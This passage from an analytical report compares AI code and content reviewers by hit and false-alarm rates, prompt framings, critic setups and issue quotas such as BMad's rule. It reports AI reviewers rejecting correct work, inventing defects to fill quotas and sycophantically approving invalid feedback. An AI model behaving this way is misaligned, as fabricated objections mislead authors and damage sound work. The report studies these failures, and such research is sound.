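| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% | 3.99 | −0.38 | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 2.37 | −0.63 | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 1.89 | −1.16 | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% | 0.86 | −0.21 | 17% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 each missed 4 of the 114 bugs, so recall alone would rank them equally. But Haiku rejected 2 correct modules and GPT-5.4 rejected 33. The z value is 1.811 for their shared recall, and the z values for their false-alarm rates are −2.107 for Haiku and −0.555 for GPT-5.4. Haiku's d′ is therefore 1.811 + 2.107 = 3.92, and GPT-5.4's is 1.811 + 0.555 = 2.37. Haiku's c is −½(1.811 − 2.107) = 0.15, and GPT-5.4's is −½(1.811 − 0.555) = −0.63.

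GPT-5.4 was thus worse than Haiku at telling buggy modules from correct ones, but it was also readier to object, which kept its recall high. With the same sensitivity but Haiku's threshold, it would in theory have caught about 85 percent of the bugs and rejected about 9 percent of the correct modules.

A formula gives the precision for any base rate, p, the share of submitted work that is defective:

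precision = p × recall ÷ [p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

If one module in ten is defective, a batch of 1,000 contains 100 defective modules and 900 sound ones. Each reviewer would flag about 96 of the defective modules, but Haiku would also flag about 16 sound ones and GPT-5.4 about 261. Roughly 86 percent of Haiku's objections would be correct, compared with 27 percent of GPT-5.4's. In the test, where half the modules were defective, GPT-5.4's precision was 77 percent.

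Other rows show why both d′ and c matter. GPT-4.1 was much better than Llama at telling buggy modules from correct ones, but its objections would be no more precise because it objected to more than half of the correct modules. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Haiku had nearly the same sensitivity, so Gemini's lower precision comes from its lower threshold. These figures are rough, especially for the best reviewers. If Haiku had wrongly rejected six modules instead of two, its precision at this base rate would drop from 86 to 67 percent.

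### Why the reviewers rejected correct modules

Mahmud read the false rejections and found three recurring causes. Some reviewers got Verilog's rules wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a multiplier on the mistaken grounds that shifting a 4-bit number would cut off its upper bits, but Verilog widens the number to 8 bits when the result goes into an 8-bit wire. Other reviewers added requirements about delays or reset style that were not in the specification. Others rejected legal constructs from SystemVerilog, a newer version of the language. Mahmud put 27 of GPT-4.1 mini's 61 false rejections in a category that includes bit widths and state encodings, 22 in one for timing and reset conventions, and 9 in one that includes dialect. In the other 3, the model contradicted itself.

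Models that review ordinary software make similar mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* sorted 4,190 explanations that models had given for rejecting correct Python functions. In nearly half, the model claimed in general terms that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the function would fail. In another 14 percent it added a requirement, in 13 percent it claimed a boundary error, such as a loop that stops one step early, and in 12 percent it misread the specification. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore style would probably remove few of these false alarms.

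Mahmud's instructions may have encouraged rejection. They included a warning not to assume that code is functionally correct because its syntax is valid, but no warning against inventing defects. Every model received the same instructions, so the warning cannot explain the differences between models, though it could have lowered the threshold for objecting in all of them.

Some apparent reviewer errors in such a test are errors in the test itself. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and removed 6 in which the "buggy" module failed only because of how the simulator handles time. Those 6 pairs had accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses. In the remaining pairs, all 12 reviewers rejected one supposedly correct module whose specification disagreed with the reference solution. The reviewers were arguably right, so 12 of the 325 rejections counted as false may have been correct.

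A researcher who plants simple bugs will overestimate a reviewer's sensitivity. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud compared real bugs with artificial ones made by changing a single operator or value. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, and the false-alarm rate was nearly the same for both kinds.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In the standard prompt, Mahmud asked the model for its verdict first and its reason afterwards. In a second prompt, Mahmud asked it to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step before giving a verdict. With the second prompt, three models that normally gave short answers gained 11 to 16 percentage points in accuracy, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules.

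| Reviewer | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% → 91.2% | 58.8% → 19.3% | 1.89 → 2.22 | −1.16 → −0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.4% → 86.0% | 53.5% → 18.4% | 1.85 → 1.98 | −1.01 → −0.09 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% → 96.5% | 38.6% → 15.8% | 2.10 → 2.81 | −0.76 → −0.40 |

Much of this gain came from a change of threshold. With 114 modules of each kind, chance could move each d′ in this table by about half a unit either way, so the small rises for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini may be due to chance. Their thresholds rose by about 0.9, which is too much for chance to explain. Both models objected less readily and so missed more bugs, with GPT-4.1 mini's misses rising from 3 to 16. Gemma made fewer false rejections without missing more bugs, and its larger rise in d′ suggests that it also became better at detection.

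The threshold change could still be valuable for a team with few defective modules. If one module in ten is defective, it doubles GPT-4.1 mini's precision from about 17 to 34 percent. The 13 extra misses might matter more if a missed bug could end up in a manufactured chip.

To find out which part of the new prompt helped, Mahmud tested the order and the tracing instruction separately on these three models. Putting the reason before the verdict, without the tracing instruction, raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the model to trace the circuit after giving its verdict tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by 1 point. Both changes together raised accuracy by 13 points.

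A language model writes its answer from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the verdict cannot change it. In 15 responses to the standard prompt, the reasoning after the verdict reached the opposite conclusion. One of Gemma's responses, for example, called a module correct and then showed that it computed the wrong logical function. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, the prompt also asked for the verdict first, which may help explain why asking for explanations often made reviewers more likely to reject correct code.

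The new order did little for models that already reasoned at length. Asking one model the same question five times and taking the majority answer did not help either. When Mahmud tested this with three models, 93 to 94 percent of the modules received the same verdict all five times, so most errors were consistent and voting could not cancel them out.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will reject most buggy modules, sometimes without noticing the bug. An author who receives such a review might change a working line and leave the bug in place. Mahmud therefore checked the explanations given for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts.

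Two models from different companies compared each explanation with the specification, both versions of the module and the simulator's output, without knowing which reviewer had written the explanation. A third model settled their disagreements, and a person checked every explanation that the models judged to describe a nonexistent defect. Of the explanations, 1,234, or 94 percent, identified the real defect. Another 50 contained a false technical claim, 23 were too vague to be useful, and 2 remained in dispute.

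When the strongest reviewers flagged a buggy module, they almost always identified the real defect. GPT-4.1 flagged 112 buggy modules and named the real defect in 103. Llama flagged 84 but named the real defect in only 47, and counting only those 47 lowers its recall from 74 percent to 41 percent. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected one module whose reset took effect at the wrong moment, but they objected to a legal way of declaring an output and didn't mention the reset.

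Each model that did the checking rated explanations from its own company's models more favourably, by up to 9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The human check confirmed 48 of the 50 false claims, which supports that count. Only a sample of the models' larger set of approvals was checked, and 94 of the 96 explanations in it held up under a strict reading.

### Argument graphs

*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) reports a milder version of the same imbalance outside programming. An argument graph is a diagram of a text's reasoning, with links that show which statements support or attack others. The researchers took 112 short texts with correct graphs drawn by people, and made damaged copies of the graphs by removing a required field, repeating an identifier, pointing a link at a statement that did not exist, or making statements support each other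 in a circle. They then had Gemini 3.7 Flash review each graph three times.

Gemini found every repeated identifier and broken link, 97 percent of the circles, and at least 93 percent of the missing fields. It also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs. Its recall of about 98 percent and false-alarm rate of 9.8 percent give a d′ above 3 and a c of about −0.4. It did far better than most of Mahmud's weaker reviewers. Still, if only one graph in ten were damaged, nearly half of the graphs it flagged would be correct.

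Some of the false alarms occurred because Gemini read an exception, a statement that blocks an argument if it is true, as support. It objected to 13.8 percent of the graphs that contained exceptions and 5.6 percent of the others. It also changed its verdict on 6.2 percent of the correct graphs when given the same input again.

Bąba and Chudziak excluded complaints about labels they had assigned mechanically, because many of those complaints were justified. An ordinary program checking the same four properties made no errors and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with nearly three seconds for Gemini. The study covers one model and one collection of small graphs, so the 9.8 percent is not a general rate.

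### Judges that accept too much

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite error, with model judges objecting too rarely. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts had labelled the comments from six of the models, and about 7.5 percent of those were invalid. The judges typically accepted more than 96 percent of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25 percent of the invalid ones, which Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. Overall accuracy hides this bias because a judge that accepted every comment would be right more than 92 percent of the time.

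In this task an invalid comment is the defect. A judge with a recall of exactly 25 percent and a false-alarm rate of 4 percent has a d′ of 1.08 and a c of 1.21, so it is slow to object and also poor at telling good comments from bad. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5 percent of the invalid comments but rejected 16.2 percent of the valid ones. Its recall is more than twice that of the typical judge, but its sensitivity is no higher, with a d′ of 1.07. Its c is only 0.45, so it objects more readily.

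*Judging the Judges* (2024), an earlier study of lenient judges, treats a judge as applying the criteria some of the time and guessing the rest. By this account, the typical judge of student feedback applies the criteria to about 21 percent of comments and, when it guesses, says "valid" 95 percent of the time. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 in Mahmud's test applies the criteria 39 percent of the time and, when it guesses, says "correct" only 3 percent of the time. These figures restate the error rates and do not show what happens inside the models, but they do show how strongly the models' default answers differed.

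The choice of models cannot explain the difference, because both studies included GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. They caught at least 97 percent of the hardware bugs, while even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge that rejected feedback most often, caught little more than half of the invalid comments.

One likely explanation is that the same mistake causes opposite errors in the two tasks. Suppose a model misidentifies a correct loop as stopping one step too early. It would then reject correct code when reviewing the program, but accept an invalid comment when judging one that makes this claim. About four-fifths of the invalid comments in Jain and colleagues' data were incorrect suggestions of this general kind, and the rest referred to code that did not exist. The students' programs were also in fact wrong, so a claim that something needed fixing would have sounded plausible.

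The rules for a valid answer also differed. Jain and colleagues counted a comment as valid even if it only explained the code or suggested an optional improvement. A hardware module had to meet every requirement, so a reviewer could reject it by imagining a single violation.

Both prompts were also biased towards the error that followed. Jain and colleagues presented the comments as a teaching assistant's work. They did state in their prompt that comments might be invalid, but its excerpt of a worked example ended in the verdict "valid". Mahmud warned in the prompt against trusting code just because it looked right. The choice of words may also matter. Dong and colleagues found that four of the 16 models they examined looked reluctant to act mainly because of a bias towards answering "No".

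The order of analysis and verdict probably explains less. Jain and colleagues asked for an analysis before each verdict, an order that made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini less likely to object in Mahmud's test. But GPT-4.1 mini still caught 86 percent of the hardware bugs that way.

How easily a model can see the evidence may matter more. Chen and colleagues always showed their auditors the customer review that exposed the error, and the auditors caught nearly every error. To judge a comment on a student's program, a model has to work out what the student intended, what the program does and whether the suggested fix would help. If it can't work these out, it gives its default answer.

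Neither Jain and colleagues nor Mahmud varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. If a team uses the same model to review code and to check the reviewer's objections, the model might object to correct code and then agree with its own objection.

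## What happens when the reviewer's stance is changed

The case for telling a reviewer to attack the work rests on four premises:

1. With ordinary instructions, reviewers report too few of the defects they could find.
2. Adversarial framing makes them object sooner.
3. Some of the added objections are real.
4. Someone can discard the false ones cheaply.

The argument needs all four premises. If reviewers already report nearly every defect, telling them to be suspicious adds little. If the added objections are nearly all false, or take more work to dismiss than the real ones save, an ordinary review would have been better. There is good experimental evidence that framing makes reviewers object sooner. The other three premises hold for some tasks and models and fail for others.

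### Whether ordinary reviewers miss too much

Some ordinary reviewers miss a great deal. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Codex often dismissed an instruction file in a single sentence, and a demand to look harder might have helped it. But OpenCode and Claude wrote full reviews and still missed nearly everything human reviewers had raised. In some of these misses, the AI reviewer recommended the opposite of what the human reviewer wanted or made up a concern of its own, so it was not holding back objections it had noticed.

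*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests why a critic might approve a wrong answer. A critic model reviewed another model's answers to puzzles and programming tasks. In 85 to 100 percent of the reviews that endorsed a wrong answer, the critic had adopted the first model's account of the problem, such as its guess at a puzzle's rule, and checked the answer against that. Critics that reached the right verdict nearly always worked out the problem themselves. An adversarial framing might therefore help if it gets the critic to work out the problem itself, but not if it only makes the critic more negative, because the critic would still be checking the answer against a mistaken account.

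Other reviewers have little to gain from an adversarial stance, because most of the models Mahmud tested on hardware code missed very few bugs and their main fault was rejecting correct modules.

A reviewer can also miss defects while objecting to almost everything, as DeepSeek did when Ulesov and colleagues asked it to audit trading code without telling it what to look for. It found every example of three well-known flaws, such as the use of future prices, but only one of six cases in which the code had prepared its data using the whole sample, including the period reserved for testing. When the researchers listed the eight kinds of flaw in the prompt, DeepSeek caught all 48 flawed backtests, and its false alarms fell from 45 to 10. The list gave DeepSeek information it needed, which an instruction to be more suspicious would not have provided.

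*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly separates the effect of information from that of suspicion. A model judged whether chains of reasoning contained errors. Listing the types of error in the prompt raised its detection of omissions by 48 percentage points without adding false alarms. Telling it to look for omissions in particular added another 11 points but raised the false-alarm rate from 20 to 50 percent. The model also became worse at detecting contradictions and hallucinations, perhaps because it was now too ready to see omissions.

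### Whether the framing makes reviewers object sooner

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compared the scores that language models gave scientific papers under standard and strict instructions. The strict instructions lowered the mean overall score from 6.3 to 4.9, and 95 percent of the papers received a lower average score. The ranking of the papers changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. A conference that accepts the top fifth of papers would therefore make many of the same choices with either reviewer, but one that accepts every paper above a fixed score would reject many more with the strict reviewer.

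An instruction can also change what counts as a defect. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI scribes, programs that write a medical note from the conversation between a doctor and a patient. A panel of sceptical models reviewed 1,295 possible errors in these notes and kept 134 as genuine. The researchers then gave the panel's harsher sceptic a more lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable. That model kept the same 134 and another 889.

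The number of reported errors rose from 134 to 1,023, although the notes had not changed. When instructed to be sceptical, the panel doubted the objections, so it reported fewer errors. A user who asks for "a sceptical reviewer" needs to specify whether it should doubt the work or the objections to it.

Few experiments change only the reviewer's stance and count both false alarms and missed flaws. In the role experiment by Ulesov and colleagues, the suspicious roles raised more false alarms than the plain auditor and caught no more flaws. But the "skeptical reviewer" got the kind of flaw, its location and the fix all right in 45 of 48 cases, against 42 for the auditor. This may be a benefit, though a difference of three cases could easily be chance.

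The same researchers also tried the opposite of an adversarial framing by warning the models that sound backtests were common. With the warning, the number of sound backtests that DeepSeek flagged fell from 10 of 48 to none, and it still caught every flawed one. GPT-4o mini, given the same warning, also caught every flawed backtest but flagged 38 of the sound ones.

These results show that a stance can contain a factual claim as well as an attitude. "Assume this is broken" implies that defects are common, so a reviewer who believes it should object on weaker evidence. If most of the work is sound, the instruction misinforms the reviewer. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that telling models a defect was present raised both recall and false alarms in one model, but barely changed five others that already flagged nearly everything.

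### Asking for an explanation and a fix

A prompt can make a reviewer harsher without hostile wording. Jin and Chen, in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python programs, each in a correct and a buggy version, and asked whether the code met its requirement. The shortest prompt required only a yes or no. The next also required a brief explanation. The longest required a verdict, an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program.

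Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so a false positive in their paper is a missed bug and a false negative is a false alarm. The table shows their results on MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, converted to recall and false-alarm rate.

| Model | Verdict only: recall / false alarms | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% / 35.9% | 100% / 74.1% | about 100% / 87.9% |
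| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% / 34.7% | 88.9% / 35.1% | 92.3% / 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.4% / 58.5% | 93.1% / 55.7% | 94.6% / 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% / 74.7% | 99.6% / 91.9% | 98.1% / 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 94.8% / 60.9% | 92.9% / 47.8% | 95.7% / 74.3% |

GPT-4o missed 19 bugs when it gave only a verdict and none when it also had to explain the verdict. With the longest prompt, its misses stayed near zero, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. It caught 19 more bugs but raised 267 more false alarms, or about 14 for each additional bug. Half the programs in this test were buggy. If one in ten were, there would be about 126 more false alarms for each additional bug caught.

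Almost all of this change was in GPT-4o's threshold. When it had to explain its verdict, its threshold (c, by the usual formula) fell from −0.7 to −1.9, while its sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.1 to 2.5, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Gemini's error rates barely changed. Mistral rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its verdict, but more when it also had to offer a fix.

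The models gave their verdicts before any explanation or fix, so the request for these must have changed the verdicts. The longest prompt required an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have hinted that "no" was the expected answer. None of the prompts told the model to attack the code, so the experiment is indirect evidence about adversarial framing. It does show that a prompt that seems to ask for more care can easily make a model more ready to object.

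### Steering a model towards scepticism

Researchers can also change a language model's stance without changing the prompt. As the model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, or vector, to the activations at one layer to push the model towards some behaviour.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, added vectors for three critical roles (sceptic, devil's advocate and judge) to two models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. Other researchers had made the vectors by recording the difference between a model's activations when it played a role and when it answered as usual. Kelkar and colleagues used 300 philosophy questions to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion.

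All three roles made both models less sycophantic. On average, their effect was 68 percent as large as that of a vector built to reduce sycophancy in Gemma, and 98 percent as large in Qwen. Random vectors also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, so some of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any way.

A model that disagrees with everything would also score well on this test. To check this, the researchers gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With either the sceptic or the judge vector, it gave the correct fact all 16 times, as it did without steering. With the devil's advocate vector, three of the 16 answers remained unresolved. An AI grader assessed saved excerpts of the answers. Sixteen claims are too few to detect a modest rise in errors.

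A role's name also did not reliably predict its effect. Pushing Gemma towards the "scientist" and "contrarian" roles reduced its sycophancy, but Qwen became less sycophantic when the researchers pushed it away from those roles. The experiment supports the idea that a critical stance makes a model less ready to agree, but the researchers did not ask the models to find defects, and they did not score answers to the philosophy questions for correctness.

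### Whether the extra objections are real

In 2024 it seemed that finding more bugs might mean accepting more false objections. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and then ranked critiques of the code. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

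Critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention the inserted bug, and models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. This supports the premise that some added objections are real, though McAleese and colleagues note that a longer list of claims is also more likely to include a trivial complaint.

They then found a way to choose the balance without retraining the model or making its instructions harsher. They repeatedly forced CriticGPT to quote another piece of the code and comment on it, keeping the most promising versions as they went. This gave 28 candidate critiques, and they picked the one with the highest total:

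total = predicted quality + length bonus × number of quoted passages

With a larger bonus, the search picked longer critiques, which covered more of the serious problems but also contained more spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for the people who rate ChatGPT's answers.

Training improved the trade-off between missed bugs and false claims, whereas the length bonus only moved a critic along it. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, when both were tested on bugs that people had found in real use. However, the test sets contained only code with known bugs, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate on sound code.

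Later work found that changing the prompt can also sometimes reduce both missed flaws and false alarms. Ulesov and colleagues' list of flaws raised DeepSeek's recall while cutting its false alarms, which changing the threshold alone cannot do. But changing the prompt can also add false objections and very few real ones, as it did for GPT-4o on MBPP.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a more favourable result for strictness. Ten models that can read both images and text judged answers accompanied by persuasive explanations. Telling them to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25 percent, compared with judging the same explanations without that instruction. With the instruction, they also accepted 11 percent more correct answers than judges who saw no explanation. But the explanations alone might have raised acceptance,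 so the instruction could still have made judges reject some correct answers. The effect varied from judge to judge.

The share of objections that are false can mislead on its own. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested reviewers on real scientific papers, including copies without planted errors. On the machine-learning papers without planted errors, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections with an ordinary prompt, and a panel judged 12 of them clearly false. With a more structured prompt, it raised 69, of which 9 were clearly false. The false share rose from 9 to 13 percent even though the number of false objections fell. The structured prompt mostly removed general criticisms, which were rarely wrong.

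As with the hardware reviewers, a correct rejection could come with the wrong explanation. In Jin and Chen's experiment, when GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program under the longest prompt, its explanation usually described the symptom correctly but named the right type of bug in only 58 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the collection of programs. GPT-4o also did the grading, so these figures are approximate.

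### Six critics for data cleaning

The broadest comparison of reviewer stances comes from data cleaning, which means finding and correcting errors in tables. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), one model did the task and a second criticised its answer, which the first could revise for up to three rounds. The six versions of the critic's instructions ranged from adversarial ("find errors and challenge every claim") to constructive, with the critic acting as a collaborator.

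The critics were tested on four tasks. Two involved finding errors and were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the third, the author planned a sequence of cleaning steps, scored by the share that referred to existing columns. In the fourth, it filled in missing values. The table shows the change in score, in points, compared with an author working alone.

| Critic | Finding wrong cells | Finding errors, second test | Planning the cleaning | Filling in missing values |
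|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | +18.5 | −2.0 | −6.7 | −2.0 |
| Adversarial language removed | +21.9* | +1.0 | −7.4 | −3.0 |
| Verification (checks facts) | +12.3 | +1.0 | −2.9* | −1.5 |
| Constructive | +27.2* | +4.0 | −2.8* | −1.5 |
| Checklist | +12.6 | 0.0 | +1.2 | −10.5 |
| Minimal instructions | +22.6* | −16.0 | +1.1* | −6.5 |

\* Based on 20 tasks. The other results use 100 or 200.

All six critics helped the author find wrong cells, and the constructive critic helped most, so a reviewer does not need a hostile stance to be useful. The ranking of the critics is much less certain than the general improvement. The three largest gains came from the three critics tested on only 20 tables, and the adversarial critic did best among the three tested on 100. Its gain was 18.5 points, but in the study's main experiment, which used a different selection of 100 tables, the gain from an adversarial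 critic was 27.4 points. If the choice of tables can change the result by nine points, the constructive critic's 8.7-point lead over the adversarial one may not reflect its stance.

In the main experiment, the precision of the author's list of wrong cells rose from 28 to 69 percent with the critic, and recall from 17 to 44 percent. Repeated attempts cannot explain the gain, because a majority vote over five of the author's own answers gave no improvement. For this task, the researchers report precision and recall only for the default adversarial critic, so readers cannot tell whether the six stances differed in sensitivity or only in threshold.

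In this task the author was looking for defects, and the critic was checking the defects it reported. Much of the improvement came from removing false reports. The critic's role was closer to that of a refuter, who tries to disprove objections, than to that of a reviewer attacking finished work.

The gain was also smaller for Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, at between 7 and 8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to gain 31 points, but mainly because the exchange with the critic helped it produce answers in a readable format. With stricter formatting instructions, its gain fell to 1.4 points. On the second error-finding test, results for the six critics ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 16.

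Results were worse for planning and filling in values. Every critic reduced the number of missing values the author filled in correctly, and four of the six made its cleaning plans worse. The adversarial critic raised 23.5 objections per plan, compared with 2.9 from the verification critic and 3.0 from the checklist critic. The author agreed with 95.3 percent of what the adversarial critic told it, and 51.9 percent of the cleaning steps it then added addressed problems that did not exist.

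This is direct evidence on whether the extra objections are real. About half of the added steps addressed a real problem, but the author's plans covered about the same share of the columns that needed cleaning whichever critic it had. The adversarial critic mostly led the author to clean columns that were already fine. The share of targeted columns that needed cleaning was 46 percent without a critic, 35 percent with the adversarial critic, and 51 percent with the checklist.

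A critic without the adversarial language still lowered the planning score by 7.4 points, so hostile wording is probably not the main cause of the drop. Parmar and colleagues point to the number of objections, because the checklist and minimal critics raised fewer and slightly improved the plans.

The checklist critic did best at planning and worst at filling in missing values. One item on its list was to check whether a value exists in the table. This is a reasonable test of a claim about an existing cell, but the correct value for an empty cell may not appear anywhere else in the table. For example, if a table lists each town once with its postcode and one postcode is missing, the check will reject the correct postcode because it isn't in the table. The critic wrongly rejected 66.3 percent of valid entries this way, even though it had no adversarial framing.

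### What a false objection costs

If an author acts on false objections, they damage sound work. Parmar and colleagues describe this with a condition for when a critic helps. Let *a* be the share of items the author got right on its own, *v* the share of items the critic judges correctly, and *r* the chance that the author's repair is right once the critic has found a real error. The critic improves the work if:

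(1 − a) × v × r > a × (1 − v)

The left side is the share of items the critic rescues, and the right side is the share it spoils. Suppose the author gets 87 percent of the items right, the critic judges 90 percent correctly, and one repair in five succeeds. The critic then rescues 0.13 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 2.3 percent of the items, and spoils 0.87 × 0.1, or 8.7 percent, so it makes the author's work worse overall.

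The condition uses one number for the critic's accuracy, which hides its threshold. If the critic's two error rates are kept separate, it becomes:

(1 − a) × recall × r > a × false-alarm rate

An adversarial framing that lowers the reviewer's threshold for reporting a flaw leads it to catch more real flaws but also to report more false ones. The better the author, the more the false ones matter. Parmar and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The critic lowered the score by 6.3 points on tasks where the author's first plan was nearly perfect and raised it by 3.2 on tasks where the first plan was poor. They also claim that their condition predicts the direction of the effect for every type of task they studied, but this evidence is weaker because they classed the critic's accuracy as "high" or "low" for most of the tasks instead of measuring it.

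People can discard false objections better than this author did. McAleese and colleagues gave programmers CriticGPT's comments as a starting point, and the programmers often deleted some of them. The resulting critiques included fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's own. Compared with critiques programmers wrote without help, they included more such problems but also covered more of the serious ones. But the work took skill, and programmers typically spent about fifty minutes on each critique.

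At a larger scale, checking false objections can become too much work. *Refute-or-Promote* gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose project paid people for reports of security flaws. The project permanently closed the scheme after AI-generated reports pushed the share of valid reports below 5 percent. Those reports did not necessarily come from adversarial prompts, but the maintainers faced the same problem as any author with a long list of mostly false objections.

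Sorting the objections by the reviewer's confidence does not reliably help. In Ulesov and colleagues' tests, 35 percent of the most confident verdicts on sound backtests were false alarms.

Running the code works better. Jin and Chen built a filter that starts when a model rejects a program and proposes a fix. It runs the original and the fixed program on the exercise's own tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. The filter overrules the rejection if both programs pass and behave the same way, because the fix was unnecessary, or if the original passes and the fix fails. The rejection stands if the original fails and the fix passes.

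On MBPP, the filter cut the average false-alarm rate from 69 to 29 percent, and the models missed only slightly more bugs. But the filter relied on the tests that came with the exercises. A team with tests that good could run them before asking for a review. If the tests were weaker or missing, the filter would probably overrule fewer false alarms or let more bugs through.

Parmar and colleagues also tried keeping the critic adversarial while having it back its objections with evidence. Claude's score for data-cleaning plans fell from 0.814 with no critic to 0.743 with a critic that could only read and write text. When the critic could run Python on the table to check its objections, the score was 0.817, about the same as with no critic. The researchers also told the author to accept only objections that cited specific evidence from the data, and the score rose to 0.867. This was the first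 version of their critic to produce significantly better plans than the author working alone.

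## Reviewers required to report a minimum number of problems

An issue quota requires a reviewer to report a minimum number of problems, even when the work is sound. A reviewer that is only told to be adversarial can still report none. The UW-Madison DSI handout, for example, sets no minimum, and students must explain with evidence why each finding is valid or false.

### The BMad rule

The best-known rule of this kind is in BMad Method, which requires a halt when a reviewer finds nothing. BMad argues that ordinary reviewers skim the work, notice nothing and approve it. They may also defer to a senior author or approve quickly to clear a queue. A reviewer who cannot approve straight away has to keep looking, and may ask what is missing as well as what is wrong. BMad gives no measurements to support this.

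The documented rule is not quite a quota, because a reviewer can satisfy it with an empty report that explains the lack of findings. The workflow file that a coding agent loads, BMad Method's *bmad-review-adversarial-general*, is stricter. It describes the author as a "clueless weasel" and requires the reviewer to "find at least ten issues to fix or improve". A reviewer with no findings must re-analyse the work or ask for guidance, and the file does not mention explaining the empty result. This requirement applies only when there are no findings, so a reviewer with four can still write its report. The reviewer can also fill the list with suggestions that are not defects, because the instruction includes the words "or improve".

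BMad has since dropped part of the rule. In the release notes for *BMAD-METHOD v6.0.4*, the developers say they removed the halt from a separate edge-case reviewer because it "was pressuring the LLM to hallucinate findings". They don't report how often this happened, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in their own product, so their account deserves some weight. The newer review instructions on Tessl include "never pad to look thorough", but the adversarial reviewer still treats an empty result as suspicious.

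### The arithmetic of a quota

A quota limits precision even if the reviewer is perfect. Suppose that the reviewer finds every real defect, reports nothing false by choice, and adds filler only when it has too few defects to meet the quota. Suppose also that defects follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at a steady average rate. With an average of *m* defects per piece of work and a quota of *k*, the average amount of filler is:

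filler = sum of (k − n) × P(n), for n from 0 to k − 1

Here P(n) is the probability that a piece of work has exactly *n* defects. The highest possible precision is then:

precision = m ÷ (m + filler)

Suppose reviewers must report at least three problems in each piece of work, and defects follow a Poisson distribution with an average of one per piece. About 37 percent of pieces have no defects, so the reviewer must add three filler items. Another 37 percent have one defect and require two filler items, and 18 percent have two defects and require one. That averages 2.02 filler items for each real defect, so at most 33 percent of the reported problems can be real.

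| Average number of real defects | Quota of 1 | Quota of 3 | Quota of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 17% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 33% | 10% |
| 3 | 98% | 82% | 30% |
| 5 | over 99% | 97% | 50% |

If reviewers must report ten problems in work that averages half a defect, their precision can be at most 5 percent, about the level at which curl closed its bounty scheme. The maximum is lower when defects are concentrated in a few pieces of work. With a quota of three, it is 33 percent if every piece has one defect, but 27 percent if one piece in ten has ten defects and the rest have none.

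Repeated passes also lower precision, because the author repairs real defects while the quota stays the same. Suppose the work starts with an average of one defect, the quota is three, and the reviewer finds half of the remaining defects on each pass, which the author fixes without adding new ones. Precision is then at most 17 percent on the first pass, 8 percent on the second and 4 percent on the third. Over the three passes, the reviewer reports 0.9 real defects and 8.1 filler items. Without the quota, it would have reported the same defects and no filler. BMad itself recommends one pass for normal work and two for critical work, because later passes mostly produce noise.

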